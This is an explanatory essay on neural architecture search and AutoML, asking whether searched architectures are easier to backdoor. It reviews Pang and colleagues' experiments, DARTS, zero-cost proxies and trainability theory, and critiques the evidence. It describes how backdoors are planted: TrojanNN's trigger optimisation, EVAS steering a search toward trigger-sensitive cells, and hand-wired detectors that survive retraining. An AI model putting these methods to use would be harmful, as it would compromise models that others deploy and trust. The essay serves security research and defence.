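# Neural architecture search and AutoML as a source of backdoor-prone architectures

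## How architecture search works and what a backdoor is

A neural network's architecture is the set of operations it applies to its input and the connections between them. Its weights are the numbers inside those operations, which training adjusts. For most of the history of deep learning, engineers designed architectures by hand. Neural architecture search (NAS) uses a program to design them. NAS is one part of automated machine learning (AutoML). In *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), White, Safari and colleagues use that term for automating every step from cleaning the data to choosing the architecture and the training settings. NAS dates back to the late 1980s, but it drew wide attention only after a 2017 paper by Zoph and Le. Microsoft, Google and IBM offer AutoML products, as Pang, Xi and colleagues noted in *On the Security Risks of AutoML* (2021).

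A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a trained model. The model works normally until a particular change to the input, the trigger, makes it give an answer the attacker chose. Attackers usually plant backdoors by corrupting the training data or altering the weights, and most defences are designed to check those. In 2021 Pang and colleagues tested whether the architecture matters too by comparing networks from ten search methods with hand-designed ones. They found the searched networks easier to attack in several ways, including through backdoors. *Neural Architectural Backdoors* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2022) reported that an attacker can steer a search toward networks that respond to triggers even when the victim trains them on clean data. Both experiments used small image classifiers. How significant these results are depends on what a search optimises and what it leaves out.

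### The three parts of a search

The 2018 survey *Neural Architecture Search* divides architecture search into a search space, a search strategy and a performance estimate.

The search space is the set of architectures that the program may return. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *NATS-Bench*, published one small enough to train in full. Its unit is a cell, a small graph of operations that the network repeats. The cell has four nodes; call them 0, 1, 2 and 3. Node 0 receives the cell's input and node 3 delivers its output. A connection runs from every lower-numbered node to every higher-numbered one (0→1, 0→2, 0→3, 1→2, 1→3, 2→3), which makes six. Each connection carries one of five operations:

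- zeroize, which cuts the connection;
- a skip connection, which passes the data on unchanged;
- a 1-by-1 convolution, which mixes the channels at each pixel using learned weights;
- a 3-by-3 convolution, which does the same over each pixel's neighbourhood;
- 3-by-3 average pooling, which blurs each neighbourhood and has no weights.

Each node sums its inputs. Five options on each of six connections give $5^6 = 15{,}625$ cells, but many of them compute the same function. For example, if all other connections are cut, a 3-by-3 convolution on 0→1 followed by a skip connection on 1→3 is equivalent to the same convolution on 0→2 followed by a skip connection on 2→3. Dong and colleagues count about 6,500 distinct cells.

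The search chooses only what goes inside the cell. A fixed skeleton stacks the cell in three groups of five, so whatever the search picks appears fifteen times in the finished network. Other popular spaces are far larger, and White and colleagues count more than $10^{20}$ architectures in the largest. People have nearly always designed these spaces by hand, though that is changing. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026) had a language model write a seed network and then divide it into slots with interchangeable parts. An ordinary search then chose a part for each slot. This method beat published baselines on 11 of 17 tasks.

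The search strategy decides which candidates to try. Random search samples cells and keeps the best. Evolutionary search keeps a pool of cells, copies a good one with a small change, and discards old or weak ones. Reinforcement learning trains a second program to propose cells. The choice of strategy made little difference on the NATS-Bench cell. Dong and colleagues gave each search 20,000 seconds on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, and got an average test accuracy of 94.02% from evolution and 93.86% from random search. The best cell in the space reaches 94.37%. Because good cells are easy to find, a search can also optimise for a second goal with little loss of accuracy.

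The performance estimate is a score for each candidate. It takes most of the computation in a search, because the reliable way to measure an architecture's performance is to train it. Two searches from 2018 used 2,000 and 3,150 GPU days (one GPU day is one graphics processor running for one day). Nearly all searches therefore use shortcuts, and the most common is to stop training early. Dong and colleagues trained every cell for 12 epochs (passes over the training data) and again for 200, because they judged 12 too few to rank the candidates reliably. Six years later, Jeong and colleagues still evaluated candidates after 30% of their intended training.

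Whichever shortcut the search uses, its score is a proxy for accuracy on ordinary held-out images and does not account for triggered inputs. The search therefore ranks two equally accurate cells the same, even if one is much easier to backdoor.

### DARTS step by step

The strategies above treat each candidate architecture as a black box. They propose one, train it, score it, and repeat. *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018), short for differentiable architecture search, instead chooses the architecture using gradient descent, the same method of small, error-reducing steps that trains the weights.

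**Mixing the operations.** DARTS does not commit to one operation per connection during the search. It runs all of them and blends their outputs. Call the five operations on a connection $o_1$ to $o_5$. Each gets an adjustable number, $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$, separate for every connection. A softmax turns these numbers into shares $s_1$ to $s_5$ that add up to one, and the shares weight the blend:

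$$s_k = \frac{e^{\alpha_k}}{e^{\alpha_1} + \dots + e^{\alpha_5}}, \qquad \text{blend}(x) = s_1 o_1(x) + \dots + s_5 o_5(x)$$

Suppose the skip connection on edge 0→1 has $\alpha = 1$, the 3-by-3 convolution has $\alpha = 0.5$ and the other three operations have $\alpha = 0$. The skip connection then makes up about 37% of the blend, the 3-by-3 convolution 22%, and each of the rest just under 14%. Across the whole cell, the search adjusts thirty such numbers instead of choosing among 15,625 candidates.

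**The two-level objective.** The search wants the $\alpha$ that gives the lowest loss (error score) on validation data, which the weights have not seen. But the weights must suit the architecture, so a second minimisation sits inside the first:

$$\min_{\alpha}\ \mathcal{L}_{val}(w^*(\alpha), \alpha) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(\alpha) = \arg\min_{w}\ \mathcal{L}_{train}(w, \alpha)$$

Read literally, this calls for training the network to the end after every small change in $\alpha$.

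DARTS approximates the fully trained weights $w^*(\alpha)$ by taking a single training step from the current weights, $w' = w - \xi \nabla_w \mathcal{L}_{train}(w, \alpha)$, where $\xi$ is the step size. It alternates between adjusting $\alpha$ to lower the validation loss at $w'$ and adjusting $w$ to lower the training loss.

A toy problem in the paper, with one architecture number and one weight, shows how the step helps. The training loss is $w^2 - 2\alpha w + \alpha^2$, which is $(w-\alpha)^2$, and the validation loss is $\alpha w - 2\alpha + 1$. Full training sets $w = \alpha$, so the validation loss becomes $(\alpha - 1)^2$ and the right answer is $\alpha = 1$. The search starts at $\alpha = 2$, $w = -2$. With $\xi = 0$, it treats the current weight as final. The slope of the validation loss in $\alpha$ is $w - 2 = -4$, so descent raises $\alpha$, away from the answer. With $\xi = 0.5$,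 the weight first moves to $w' = 2$, the value full training would give. The slope, including the effect of $\alpha$ on $w'$, is now $+2$, so descent lowers $\alpha$ toward 1.

The single step is exact here only because the toy loss is a parabola. In a real network it is a rough approximation, and Liu and colleagues knew of no guarantee that the procedure converges. The version with $\xi = 0$ takes less computation but gave worse results in their experiments.

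**Choosing the strongest operation.** To turn the blend into an ordinary network at the end of the search, each connection in the four-node cell keeps the operation with the largest $\alpha$. For their larger image-classification cells, Liu and colleagues kept the two strongest incoming operations at each node. They excluded the zero operation because raising its share only shrinks the node's values, and a later rescaling step undoes that. They then discarded the search weights and trained the chosen architecture from scratch. An attacker who corrupts the search therefore has to put anything meant to reach the victim into the choice of operations.

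DARTS cut search time to a few GPU days, but on the NATS-Bench cell with CIFAR-10, Dong and colleagues found that it soon settled on cells full of skip connections. Those cells reached only 59.8% test accuracy with $\xi = 0$ and 65.4% with the look-ahead step, which they attribute to poor gradient estimates. The shortfall was smaller on two other datasets. White and colleagues cite several papers that found the same preference for skip connections, possibly because these connections keep the training signal from fading as it passes through a deep network. The optimisation favoured a structural feature that nobody had asked for, without any attacker's involvement. In this case the damage showed up in accuracy, which people check.

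### Supernets and zero-cost proxies

The blended network in DARTS is an example of a supernet, one large network that contains every candidate as a part. All candidates share its weights, so a search can score any of them without training it separately. The four-node cell needs only 30 operations, five on each of six connections, to hold 15,625 candidates. Adding a sixth kind of operation raises the number of operations to 36 and the number of candidates to $6^6 = 46{,}656$. The search relies on the assumption that candidates rank in roughly the same order with shared weights as they would after training on their own. White and colleagues list work for and against this assumption and conclude that it is hard to predict whether it holds in a given case. Supernet methods also combine the strategy and the estimate in one mechanism, so they don't fit cleanly into the three-part scheme.

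Zero-cost proxies require no training. A proxy is a score that a program computes on an untrained network, usually from one small batch of data, and it is meant to track accuracy after training. Some proxies measure how the network's gradients behave at the start, and the simplest just counts parameters. *CoRA-NAS* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that proxies take roughly 10 to 700 milliseconds per architecture, about a hundred-thousandth of the time needed for full training. In a table in *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Weighted Response Correlation* (2025), the parameter count has a correlation of 0.75 with accuracy on NAS-Bench-201, the earlier version of the NATS-Bench cell space, and 0.44 on the larger NAS-Bench-101. The correlation for SNIP, a gradient-based proxy, falls from 0.59 to 0.16. Yang and colleagues find that no single proxy reliably beats the parameter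 count across different kinds of search space. The proxies also provide little independent evidence. *ZAPS* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.996 between the parameter count and the number of arithmetic operations on NAS-Bench-201.

Proxies matter for security mainly because they can be replaced. The search loop works the same way whatever score it ranks by, and EVAS, the 2022 attack, consists largely of substituting a score that tracks sensitivity to triggers.

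### What a backdoor is and how to measure one

For images, Pang and colleagues write the triggered input in their 2022 paper as

$$x' = x(1-m) + pm$$

where $x$ is the original image, $p$ is a pattern and $m$ is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel; the multiplication goes pixel by pixel. Where $m = 0$ the image stays as it was. Where $m = 1$ the pattern covers it. Take a dark pixel with brightness 0.2 and a white pattern with brightness 1. A mask value of 1 turns the pixel white. A mask value of 0.1 gives $0.2 \times 0.9 + 1 \times 0.1 = 0.28$, which a person would probably miss. A classic trigger is a 3-by-3 patch in one corner, which on a CIFAR-10 image covers 9 of 1,024 pixels.

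Unlike that fixed patch, an input-aware trigger varies with the image, because a second network, the trigger generator, computes the mask and pattern from each one. Defences that look for one recurring pattern have more difficulty detecting it.

To plant an ordinary backdoor, the attacker trains the model both to label clean images correctly and to assign triggered images to the attacker's target class. In 2021, Pang and colleagues wrote this objective as a sum of two losses, one for each goal, with a constant $\lambda$ that sets the balance between them. The victim notices that the model performs poorly if the first loss has too little weight, and the trigger fails if the second does.

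Each of the two demands has its own measure. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered inputs that the model labels correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that it assigns to the target class. Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, 1,000 in each of ten classes, and the attacker wants the model to label every triggered image "bird". Without the trigger, the model labels 9,400 images correctly, so clean accuracy is 94%. When the attacker adds the trigger to the 9,000 images that don't show birds, the model labels 7,200 of them "bird", so the ASR is 80%.

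The choice of denominator can make an attack look more effective than it is. If the attacker also counts the 1,000 real birds, and the model still recognises them all, the same backdoor has an ASR of 82%. A perfect classifier that ignores the trigger has an ASR of 10% by that count.

### Three claims that often run together

An architecture can be called backdoor-prone because it is easier to backdoor by poisoning the data or tampering with the weights. The attacker still needs access to one or the other, but the same effort yields a higher ASR, or a fainter trigger suffices. The 2021 paper found searched networks weaker in this sense. A buyer who trains on trusted data and keeps control of the weights faces little risk from this weakness.

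It can also mean that the network responds to triggers after clean training. Pang and colleagues claim this for EVAS, in which the attacker supplies the architecture and changes nothing else. This vulnerability is a matter of degree. In their experiments, they trained each network on clean data, then trained a trigger generator against that particular network, and then measured the ASR. Image classifiers in general can be fooled by small, carefully optimised changes to their input, called adversarial examples, even without a backdoor. A high ASR from a generator fitted to the finished network therefore proves little on its own, and should be compared with the ASR of other architectures under the same treatment.

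Lastly, somebody may have built a trigger detector into the architecture. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that a slight change to the wiring, using only common components, can create a backdoor that survives retraining from scratch on a new dataset. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, uses the term "architectural backdoors" for this kind, as distinct from weight backdoors, and gives extra subgraphs and added layers as examples. An auditor could identify the part of the network that contains such a detector, but a cell from the NATS-Bench space has no comparable part to look for, since every candidate draws on the same five operations.

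Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. The fact that a person can wire a detector by hand is no reason to think that DARTS returns one. Similarly, a network that is easy to poison may not respond unusually to triggers after clean training.

A weakness is accidental when an ordinary search, run for accuracy, returns an architecture that happens to be easy to attack, as the ten methods in the 2021 comparison did. A search is steered when an attacker changes what it optimises, as EVAS does, and publishes the result as a normal architecture. Inspecting the finished cell cannot show which happened. EVAS draws from the same 15,625 candidates as an ordinary search on NATS-Bench, so an ordinary search could return the same cell an attacker would have picked. Vetting the supplier therefore protects only against steering.

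## Evidence that ordinary searches return architectures that are easier to backdoor

Most of the evidence that ordinary searches return easier targets comes from *On the Security Risks of AutoML*, which Pang and colleagues posted in October 2021 and published in final form at USENIX Security in August 2022. They trained ten searched architectures and seven hand-designed ones in the same way, then attacked them all. Their backdoor test lets the attacker control the weights, so it measures only how easily someone can plant a backdoor.

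### The seventeen networks

Nine of the ten searched architectures came from published methods. An evolutionary search produced AmoebaNet, reinforcement learning produced NASNet, and gradient-based searches produced DARTS and most of the others. Pang and colleagues drew the tenth, which they call Random, from the search space without searching. Their default space is close to the one DARTS uses. Each connection can carry a skip connection, one of two kinds of pooling, one of six kinds of convolution, or nothing.

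The seven hand-designed architectures are VGG, ResNet, ResNeXt, WideResNet, DenseNet, DLA and BiT. They range from VGG, a plain stack of convolutions, to DenseNet, which links all its layers with skip connections. Skip connections therefore appear in both groups.

Pang and colleagues used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, which has 100 finer classes, and ImageNet32, a 60-class subset of ImageNet with the images shrunk to the same size as CIFAR's. They trained every network for 600 epochs with the same optimiser, batch size and learning-rate schedule. On CIFAR-10, the searched networks reached 96.7% to 97.2% accuracy and the hand-designed ones 95.1% to 96.8%. On ImageNet32, the searched networks reached 72.2% to 76.8% and the hand-designed ones 62.3% to 73.9%. A buyer choosing on accuracy would usually have picked a searched network.

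### How TrojanNN plants a backdoor

For the backdoor test, Pang and colleagues used TrojanNN, a three-step attack that Yingqi Liu and colleagues published in 2018. The attacker starts with a working model.

1. **Choose target neurons.** The attacker picks a few neurons in an inner layer. Pang and colleagues used two neurons in the penultimate layer, whose values the last layer converts into class scores.
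2. **Optimise a trigger for them.** The attacker adjusts the pixels of a small patch by gradient steps until the patch drives those neurons to high values. Pang and colleagues took 20 steps on a 3-by-3 patch. They set its transparency to 0.7, which normally means that 70% of the original pixel shows through.
3. **Retrain the model.** The attacker trains it further on both clean and triggered images, which changes the weights so that the patch leads to the target class.

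Suppose a target neuron has a value of about 1 on ordinary photographs and 6 when the patch is present. If retraining raises the neuron's weight toward "bird" by 2, a photograph with the patch gains 12 points on the bird score, while an ordinary photograph gains only 2. But a few clean photographs may push the neuron to 5 and gain 10 points. The model may then misclassify them as birds, which is one way a backdoor can reduce accuracy on clean images.

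The older BadNets attack uses a patch the attacker fixes in advance, which the network has to learn to recognise. TrojanNN instead fits the patch to features the network already detects. An architecture may therefore help the attacker by making an effective patch easier to find with gradients, or by letting retraining fit the clean and triggered images with less conflict between them.

### What the backdoor test found

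Pang and colleagues measured the ASR and the clean accuracy drop, which is the accuracy a model loses on ordinary images because of the attack, and averaged both over 1,000 test images from each dataset. On CIFAR-10, TrojanNN reached an ASR close to 100% on most searched networks, with a clean accuracy drop below 3 percentage points. On the DARTS network, the ASR was 99.9% and the drop was 2.7 points, which would lower its accuracy from 97.0% to about 94.3%. The attack also looked more effective against the searched networks on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet32.

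The hand-designed networks offered little protection. Pang and colleagues plotted the ASRs on axes that start at 90% or higher, so TrojanNN evidently succeeded more than 90% of the time on every network. The architectures differed in the accuracy drop and the last few points of ASR. An attacker might care more about the accuracy drop, because the victim can measure accuracy without knowing that a trigger exists.

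Pang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with one, two, four and eight target neurons. The searched networks had a higher ASR and a smaller accuracy drop at every setting. As the number of target neurons rose from one to four, the two groups' ASRs moved closer together, while the difference in accuracy drop tended to grow. Pang and colleagues suggest that extra target neurons make the trigger more effective but disturb the model's handling of clean images, and that searched networks suffer less from this trade-off. If so, architecture affects the ASR most when the attacker targets few neurons, and affects stealth more as the number grows.

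Most of the searched networks gave similar results, but Random, which came from the same space without a search, did not. Pang and colleagues infer that the search itself favours vulnerable structures. Random is a sensible control, but the evidence from it is limited. They give no number for Random outside the plot and leave it out of the comparison of target neurons. It is also a single draw, and another random cell might have given results similar to those of the searched networks.

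### Evasion and mislabelled training data

The searched networks also did worse against two attacks that plant no backdoor. In an evasion attack, the attacker feeds adversarial examples to an unmodified model. Pang and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small gradient steps, and limited the change in each pixel value to 8/255 of its range. On CIFAR-10, PGD made the searched networks misclassify more than 90% of images as the class they had considered second most likely, and more than 75% as the class they had considered least likely. It succeeded less often on the hand-designed networks. The searched networks were also more vulnerable when the attacker could only query the model and had to estimate the gradients.

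The searched networks tended to fail on the same images. With changes of at most 4/255, more than 300 of 1,000 images fooled seven searched networks, while fewer than ten fooled seven hand-designed ones. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because there were only seven hand-designed networks and an image had to fool all of them to count. An image could fail to fool two or three of the searched networks and still count.

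For the poisoning test, Pang and colleagues gave random wrong labels to up to 40% of the training images. With 20% of the labels wrong on CIFAR-100, the searched networks lost 4 percentage points more accuracy on average than the hand-designed ones. The test used no trigger, so it shows only that wrong labels reduce the searched networks' accuracy more. Pang and colleagues view a backdoor attack as a combination of evasion and poisoning, and they attribute all these weaknesses to search methods favoring networks that train quickly.

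### How far the backdoor result reaches

The comparison includes only one backdoor attack, TrojanNN, which uses gradients to design its trigger. A network whose gradients are useful to an attacker would be vulnerable to TrojanNN, but not necessarily to a fixed patch like the one in BadNets. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a network is vulnerable to backdoors in general or only to triggers optimised against it.

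The nine search methods also overlap in design. All of them build networks from repeated cells, and several are variants of DARTS, so their similar results could come from a single feature they share. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that other search spaces, such as those that choose a whole chain of layers, need separate tests.

Small differences between individual networks deserve little weight. With 1,000 test images, an ASR of 95% has a standard error of

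$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{1000}} \approx 0.007,$$

or 0.7 percentage points. A one-point gap between two networks could easily be chance. Retraining the same architecture from a new random start adds further variation, and Pang and colleagues do not mention repeating their training runs. Apart from DARTS and some modified versions of its cell, readers have to take the backdoor results from plots. The same direction of difference on three datasets is better evidence than any single pair of points.

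The finding also has limited practical meaning because an attacker who can retrain the victim's model already has a good chance of success with any of the seventeen architectures. Switching from DARTS to ResNet would not make an untrusted model safe. Other researchers can rerun the comparison using code from Pang and colleagues on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, which covers all their datasets, models and attacks. The package comes with a notice that nobody will maintain it.

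### A second comparison, without backdoors

Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *On Adversarial Robustness*, compared searched and hand-designed networks under evasion attacks alone. Their results help to test whether the pattern holds beyond one research group, although they say nothing directly about backdoors. They tested five hand-designed networks and at least four searched ones on each of four datasets. The main comparison gave these accuracies under PGD, where a higher figure means a more robust network:

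| Dataset | Hand-designed networks | Searched networks |
|---|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 20.0–26.2% | 3.2–11.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.3–7.4% | 2.3–3.1% |
| Flowers-102 | 11.2–27.6% | 2.7–19.3% |
| ImageNet | 1.6–10.5% | 2.9–6.5% |

The ImageNet row counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the model's five best guesses.

The two groups separated cleanly on the CIFAR datasets, as they did for Pang and colleagues, but overlapped on the other two. DARTS beat four of the five hand-designed networks on Flowers-102, a set of flower photographs in 102 classes. On ImageNet, the weakest network in the table was the hand-designed VGG-16. The ordering also depended on the attack. On CIFAR-10, most of the searched networks did better than the hand-designed ones against FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, but they lost this advantage against PGD, which took ten.

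EfficientNet, which systematically enlarges a searched base network, makes it even harder to blame search itself. Its best version kept 17.0% accuracy under PGD on ImageNet, compared with 10.5% for the best hand-designed network. Search can evidently contribute to a comparatively robust model, at least against evasion.

Devaguptapu and colleagues also ran a better version of the random control, building networks from four random draws of cells from the DARTS space. These networks averaged 14.5% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, while DARTS and two of its variants scored between 7.1% and 9.8%. Devaguptapu and colleagues conclude that the weakness comes from the search and not from the space. The random networks had a reported spread of 4.7 points around their average, so some may have been no better than the searched cells. Their clean accuracy was also about 1.5 points lower. Still, the result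 over four draws agrees with that of the single Random network, which makes Pang and colleagues' inference more plausible.

Devaguptapu and colleagues used pretrained models or trained each network until it matched its published accuracy, so differences in training could explain part of the gap they found. Pang and colleagues trained every network the same way, but they used 600 epochs, the standard schedule for DARTS networks, and a shared schedule can suit one group better. The schedule did no obvious harm to the hand-designed networks, whose CIFAR-10 accuracy was higher than in Devaguptapu and colleagues' experiment.

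Network size is another possible explanation. Devaguptapu and colleagues found that larger members of a network family usually resisted PGD better, up to about 20 million parameters. Their DARTS network for CIFAR-10 had only 3.35 million. Pang and colleagues do not report parameter counts, so it is unclear how much of their gap would remain between networks of equal size. Neither experiment shows whether size affects backdoors in the same way.

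### Later comparisons of backdoors across architectures

Later work gives some support to the idea that architecture affects backdoors, but little to the claim that searched networks are easier to backdoor. The closest comparison is in *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark that runs many attacks and defences under common conditions. With triggers in 1% of the training images, the effect of the model depended on the attack. Blended, which mixes a faint pattern into the image, had a similar attack success rate across models. BadNets worked especially well on VGG-19-BN, a hand-designed network.

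Unlike in TrojanNN, the attacker in this setting fixes the trigger in advance and reaches the model only through its training data. An earlier version of *BackdoorBench* suggests that VGG-19-BN's traditional convolutional design is good at picking up features such as the white block that BadNets uses as a trigger. It bases this on the finding that triggered images activated a larger share of the network's neurons. Pang and colleagues partly blame skip connections for the weakness of searched networks, but VGG has none, so skip connections cannot be necessary for a high ASR. The benchmark does not settle the dispute, because it calls its observations on architecture preliminary and does not compare searched models with hand-designed ones.

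Vision transformers differ even more from the networks in the 2021 comparison. They cut an image into patches and use self-attention to determine how information from each patch should affect the others. In *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022) showed that an attacker can backdoor them by poisoning a small part of the training data. They also found that methods for highlighting the image regions behind a prediction pointed to the trigger in transformers, but did not do so reliably in convolutional networks. Blocking the highlighted region at test time greatly reduced the ASR. An architecture can therefore be easy to backdoor and still make the trigger easier to find, and comparing ASRs alone would not reveal this.

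*An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks* (2024) also treats both kinds of network as vulnerable. Its attack optimises the trigger and the backdoored model together, on the grounds that designing them separately weakens the attack. Neither paper on transformers ranks them against searched convolutional networks. If stronger attacks push ASR toward 100% on every architecture, as extra target neurons began to do for TrojanNN, future comparisons will need to rely more on clean accuracy, the amount of poisoned data and how easily a defender can find the trigger.

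## Why architectures that train fast may be easier to backdoor

Pang and colleagues attribute the vulnerability of networks found by search to how quickly they train. A search scores candidates before they have finished training, so it selects architectures that learn fast, a property called trainability. These architectures tend to have a smooth loss and gradients that vary little between training examples. Both properties make the network easier to train for anyone, including an attacker who optimises a trigger or adds poisoned examples. There is good evidence that searches select fast-training architectures, but much less evidence that fast training makes a network easy to backdoor.

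### Why a search favours fast learners

Suppose a search trains every candidate for 10 epochs. Architecture A reaches 85% accuracy by then and would end at 94% with full training. Architecture B reaches only 80% but would end at 95%. The search picks A. DARTS trains the weights for only one step before each change to the architecture.

To find out what searches select, Shu, Wang and Cai (2019), in *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search*, randomly rewired the connections in cells from DARTS, ENAS, AmoebaNet and other popular searches, then trained the original and rewired versions on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The original DARTS cell learned faster and more steadily than its rewired versions at all three learning rates they tried, and at the highest, one rewired version failed to learn. The original cells did not necessarily generalise better to new images,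 as one would expect if searches favour speed over final accuracy.

The experiment shows that searches return architectures that learn fast. Shu and colleagues infer from the way the searches work that this happens because they judge candidates early in training, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation. A direct test would rerun one search with longer training per candidate and check whether the winning cells learn more slowly.

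### Loss smoothness and gradient variance

The gradient is the slope of the loss at the current weights. A loss is smooth if this slope changes slowly as the weights move. Formally, the loss $\mathcal{L}$ has smoothness constant $K$ if, for any two settings of the weights $\theta$ and $\theta'$,

$$\|\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta) - \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta')\| \le K\,\|\theta - \theta'\|.$$

A small $K$ means a smooth loss. For a network with one weight $w$ and the loss $\frac{c}{2}w^2$, the slope is $cw$, so $K = c$. Moving the weight by 0.1 changes the slope by 0.1 if $c = 1$ and by 2 if $c = 20$. In the second case, the slope at the old position is a poor estimate of the slope at the new one.

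$K$ is hard to measure in a real network, so Pang and colleagues plotted the loss around the trained weights along two random directions. The plots for DARTS and ENAS looked flatter than those for ResNet and DenseNet. Shu and colleagues saw a similar difference between the DARTS cell and its rewired versions. Two directions give only a rough picture of a loss landscape with millions of dimensions, and neither group quantifies the difference.

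Gradient variance measures how much the slope depends on which training examples the network happens to see. If $g$ is the gradient estimated from a random sample of examples and $\mathbb{E}[g]$ is its average, then

$$\text{Var}(g) = \mathbb{E}\left[\|g - \mathbb{E}[g]\|^2\right].$$

Suppose half the images give a weight a gradient of 3 and the other half give it a gradient of 1. The average is 2, the variance is 1, and every image moves the weight in the same direction as the average. If the gradients are instead 12 and −8, the average is still 2, but the variance is 100 and half the images move the weight in the opposite direction.

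Before training, Pang and colleagues found a gradient variance more than 100 times lower in the searched networks than in the hand-designed ones. This held on all three of their datasets. There are three reasons to read the figure cautiously:

- The variance of the searched networks grew during training, while that of the hand-designed networks barely changed. The gap therefore narrowed, and an attacker using TrojanNN starts from a trained network.
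- The formula does not adjust for the size of the gradients. Dividing every gradient by ten cuts the variance 100-fold without making its direction any more reliable.
- The plot by Pang and colleagues leaves out Random, their unsearched control. Including it would have helped to show whether the low variance comes from the search or from the space.

They also name a further measure of trainability that they did not test, the condition number of the neural tangent kernel.

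### The convergence bound

To connect these properties to poisoning, Pang and colleagues borrow a result from Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*. It limits how far the loss can be from its minimum after $T$ training steps. If every step has the same size $\eta$, the limit is

$$\text{expected excess loss} \le \frac{D^2 + T\eta^2\sigma^2}{T\,(2\eta - K\eta^2)}$$

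Here $D$ is the distance from the starting weights to the best weights, and $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the gradient variance. The excess loss is the loss at a randomly chosen step of the run minus the lowest possible loss.

Suppose training takes 100 steps of size 0.1, the squared distance from the start to the best weights is 4, and $K = 1$. The numerator is $4 + \sigma^2 \times 100 \times 0.01 = 4 + \sigma^2$. The denominator is $100 \times (0.2 - 0.01) = 19$. With $\sigma^2 = 100$, the bound is $104/19 \approx 5.5$. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, it falls to $5/19 \approx 0.26$. If the loss is rougher, with $K = 5$ and $\sigma^2$ still 1, the denominator drops to 15 and the bound rises to $5/15 \approx 0.33$.

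Pang and colleagues conclude that searched networks fit any data more easily than manually designed ones do. If some of the training labels are wrong, a network that fits them closely will do worse on correctly labelled test images. Pang and colleagues trained the networks for only 50 epochs in their poisoning test, so learning speed could plausibly have affected the results.

However, this bound does not apply to neural networks, because Ghadimi and Lan prove it for convex losses, and the loss of a neural network is not convex. Convex losses are bowl-shaped and have no separate valleys where training can get stuck. Pang and colleagues omit this condition when they state the theorem. For nonconvex losses, Ghadimi and Lan prove only that the gradient becomes small on average, so training reaches a nearly flat spot where the loss may still be high. Shu and colleagues use this weaker result.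 Lower variance tightens it too, so the theory supports the claim that such networks settle sooner, but it does not establish that they fit the data more closely.

The bound also applies equally to clean and poisoned examples. A network that fits everything easily should learn both the correct labels for clean images and the target class for triggered ones. That would give a high ASR with a small loss of clean accuracy, which is the pattern TrojanNN produced on the searched networks. But anything else that made a network easier to fit should also produce this pattern.

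### What an attacker gains from smooth gradients

A backdoor attacker who optimises the trigger, as in TrojanNN, also needs gradients with respect to the pixels. The evasion attack PGD shows how they help. It changes an image $x_t$ step by step:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\left(x_t + a \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(f(x_t), y))\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one image with label $y$, and $f(x_t)$ is the model's prediction. Each step moves every pixel by $a$ in the direction that raises the loss, and $\Pi$ brings the result back within the allowed amount of change. Pang and colleagues allowed PGD only three steps for the easier targets and seven for the harder ones. With so few steps, an attacker benefits if the direction that raises the loss at one step still raises it at the next.

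This requires a loss that is smooth in the pixels, whereas fast training depends on smoothness in the weights. Pang and colleagues try to connect the two with a theorem that smoothness in the weights guarantees smoothness in the input, but the proof in their 2021 version contains an error. It assumes that the squares of the weights in each row of the first layer add up to 1, then bounds the sum of their absolute values by $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of input values. For $n = 2$, that limit is 0.71, but the row (0.71, −0.71) meets the assumption and its absolute values add up to 1.41. Without the theorem, the evidence for the connection is a set of plots of the loss around sample images, in which the searched networks again looked smoother.

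A loss that is smooth in the pixels does not by itself make a network vulnerable either. If the loss is flat around an image, it is perfectly smooth, but small changes to the pixels barely affect it, so the attack fails. The attacker needs a slope that is both steep and steady, and $K$ measures only how steady it is.

Gradient variance also plays a less direct role than it seems to. An attacker with full access to the model can compute the exact gradient for a given image, so there is no sampling noise to reduce. Variance matters more for a patch that has to work on many images, or for an attacker who must estimate gradients from queries. For the patch, the relevant variance is that of the pixel gradients across images, whereas Pang and colleagues explain fast training by the variance of the weight gradients.

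They argue that a network vulnerable to both evasion and poisoning will naturally be vulnerable to backdoors, but they omit the full analysis for lack of space. Their argument has a gap, because the poisoning they tested used random wrong labels. A backdoor requires the network to learn one consistent rule while staying accurate on clean images, and a network could be good at that without being especially sensitive to random errors.

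### Wide, shallow cells and skip connections

Shu and colleagues found that popular architecture search methods favour wide, shallow cells. A cell's depth is the number of connections on the longest path from its inputs to its output. Its width is the total width of the intermediate nodes connected to the inputs, where each node has width $c$. In a shallow cell, training signals pass through fewer operations. Theoretical work has also shown that infinitely wide networks behave like linear models under gradient descent, which makes them easy to optimise.

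Pang and colleagues give these figures for the nine searched cells they attacked, leaving out Random:

| Cell | Skip connections | Width | Depth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SNAS | 4 | 4c | 2 |
| DARTS | 3 | 3c | 3 |
| AmoebaNet | 2 | 3c | 4 |
| ENAS | 2 | 5c | 2 |
| PDARTS | 2 | 2c | 4 |
| DrNAS | 1 | 2c | 4 |
| NASNet | 1 | 5c | 2 |
| PC-DARTS | 1 | 4c | 2 |
| SGAS | 1 | 2c | 3 |

The paper reports an average width of 3.3c and an average depth of 2.8, although the depths in the table average 2.9. It also describes the cells as overusing skip connections, which fits SNAS and DARTS better than the four cells that have only one skip connection.

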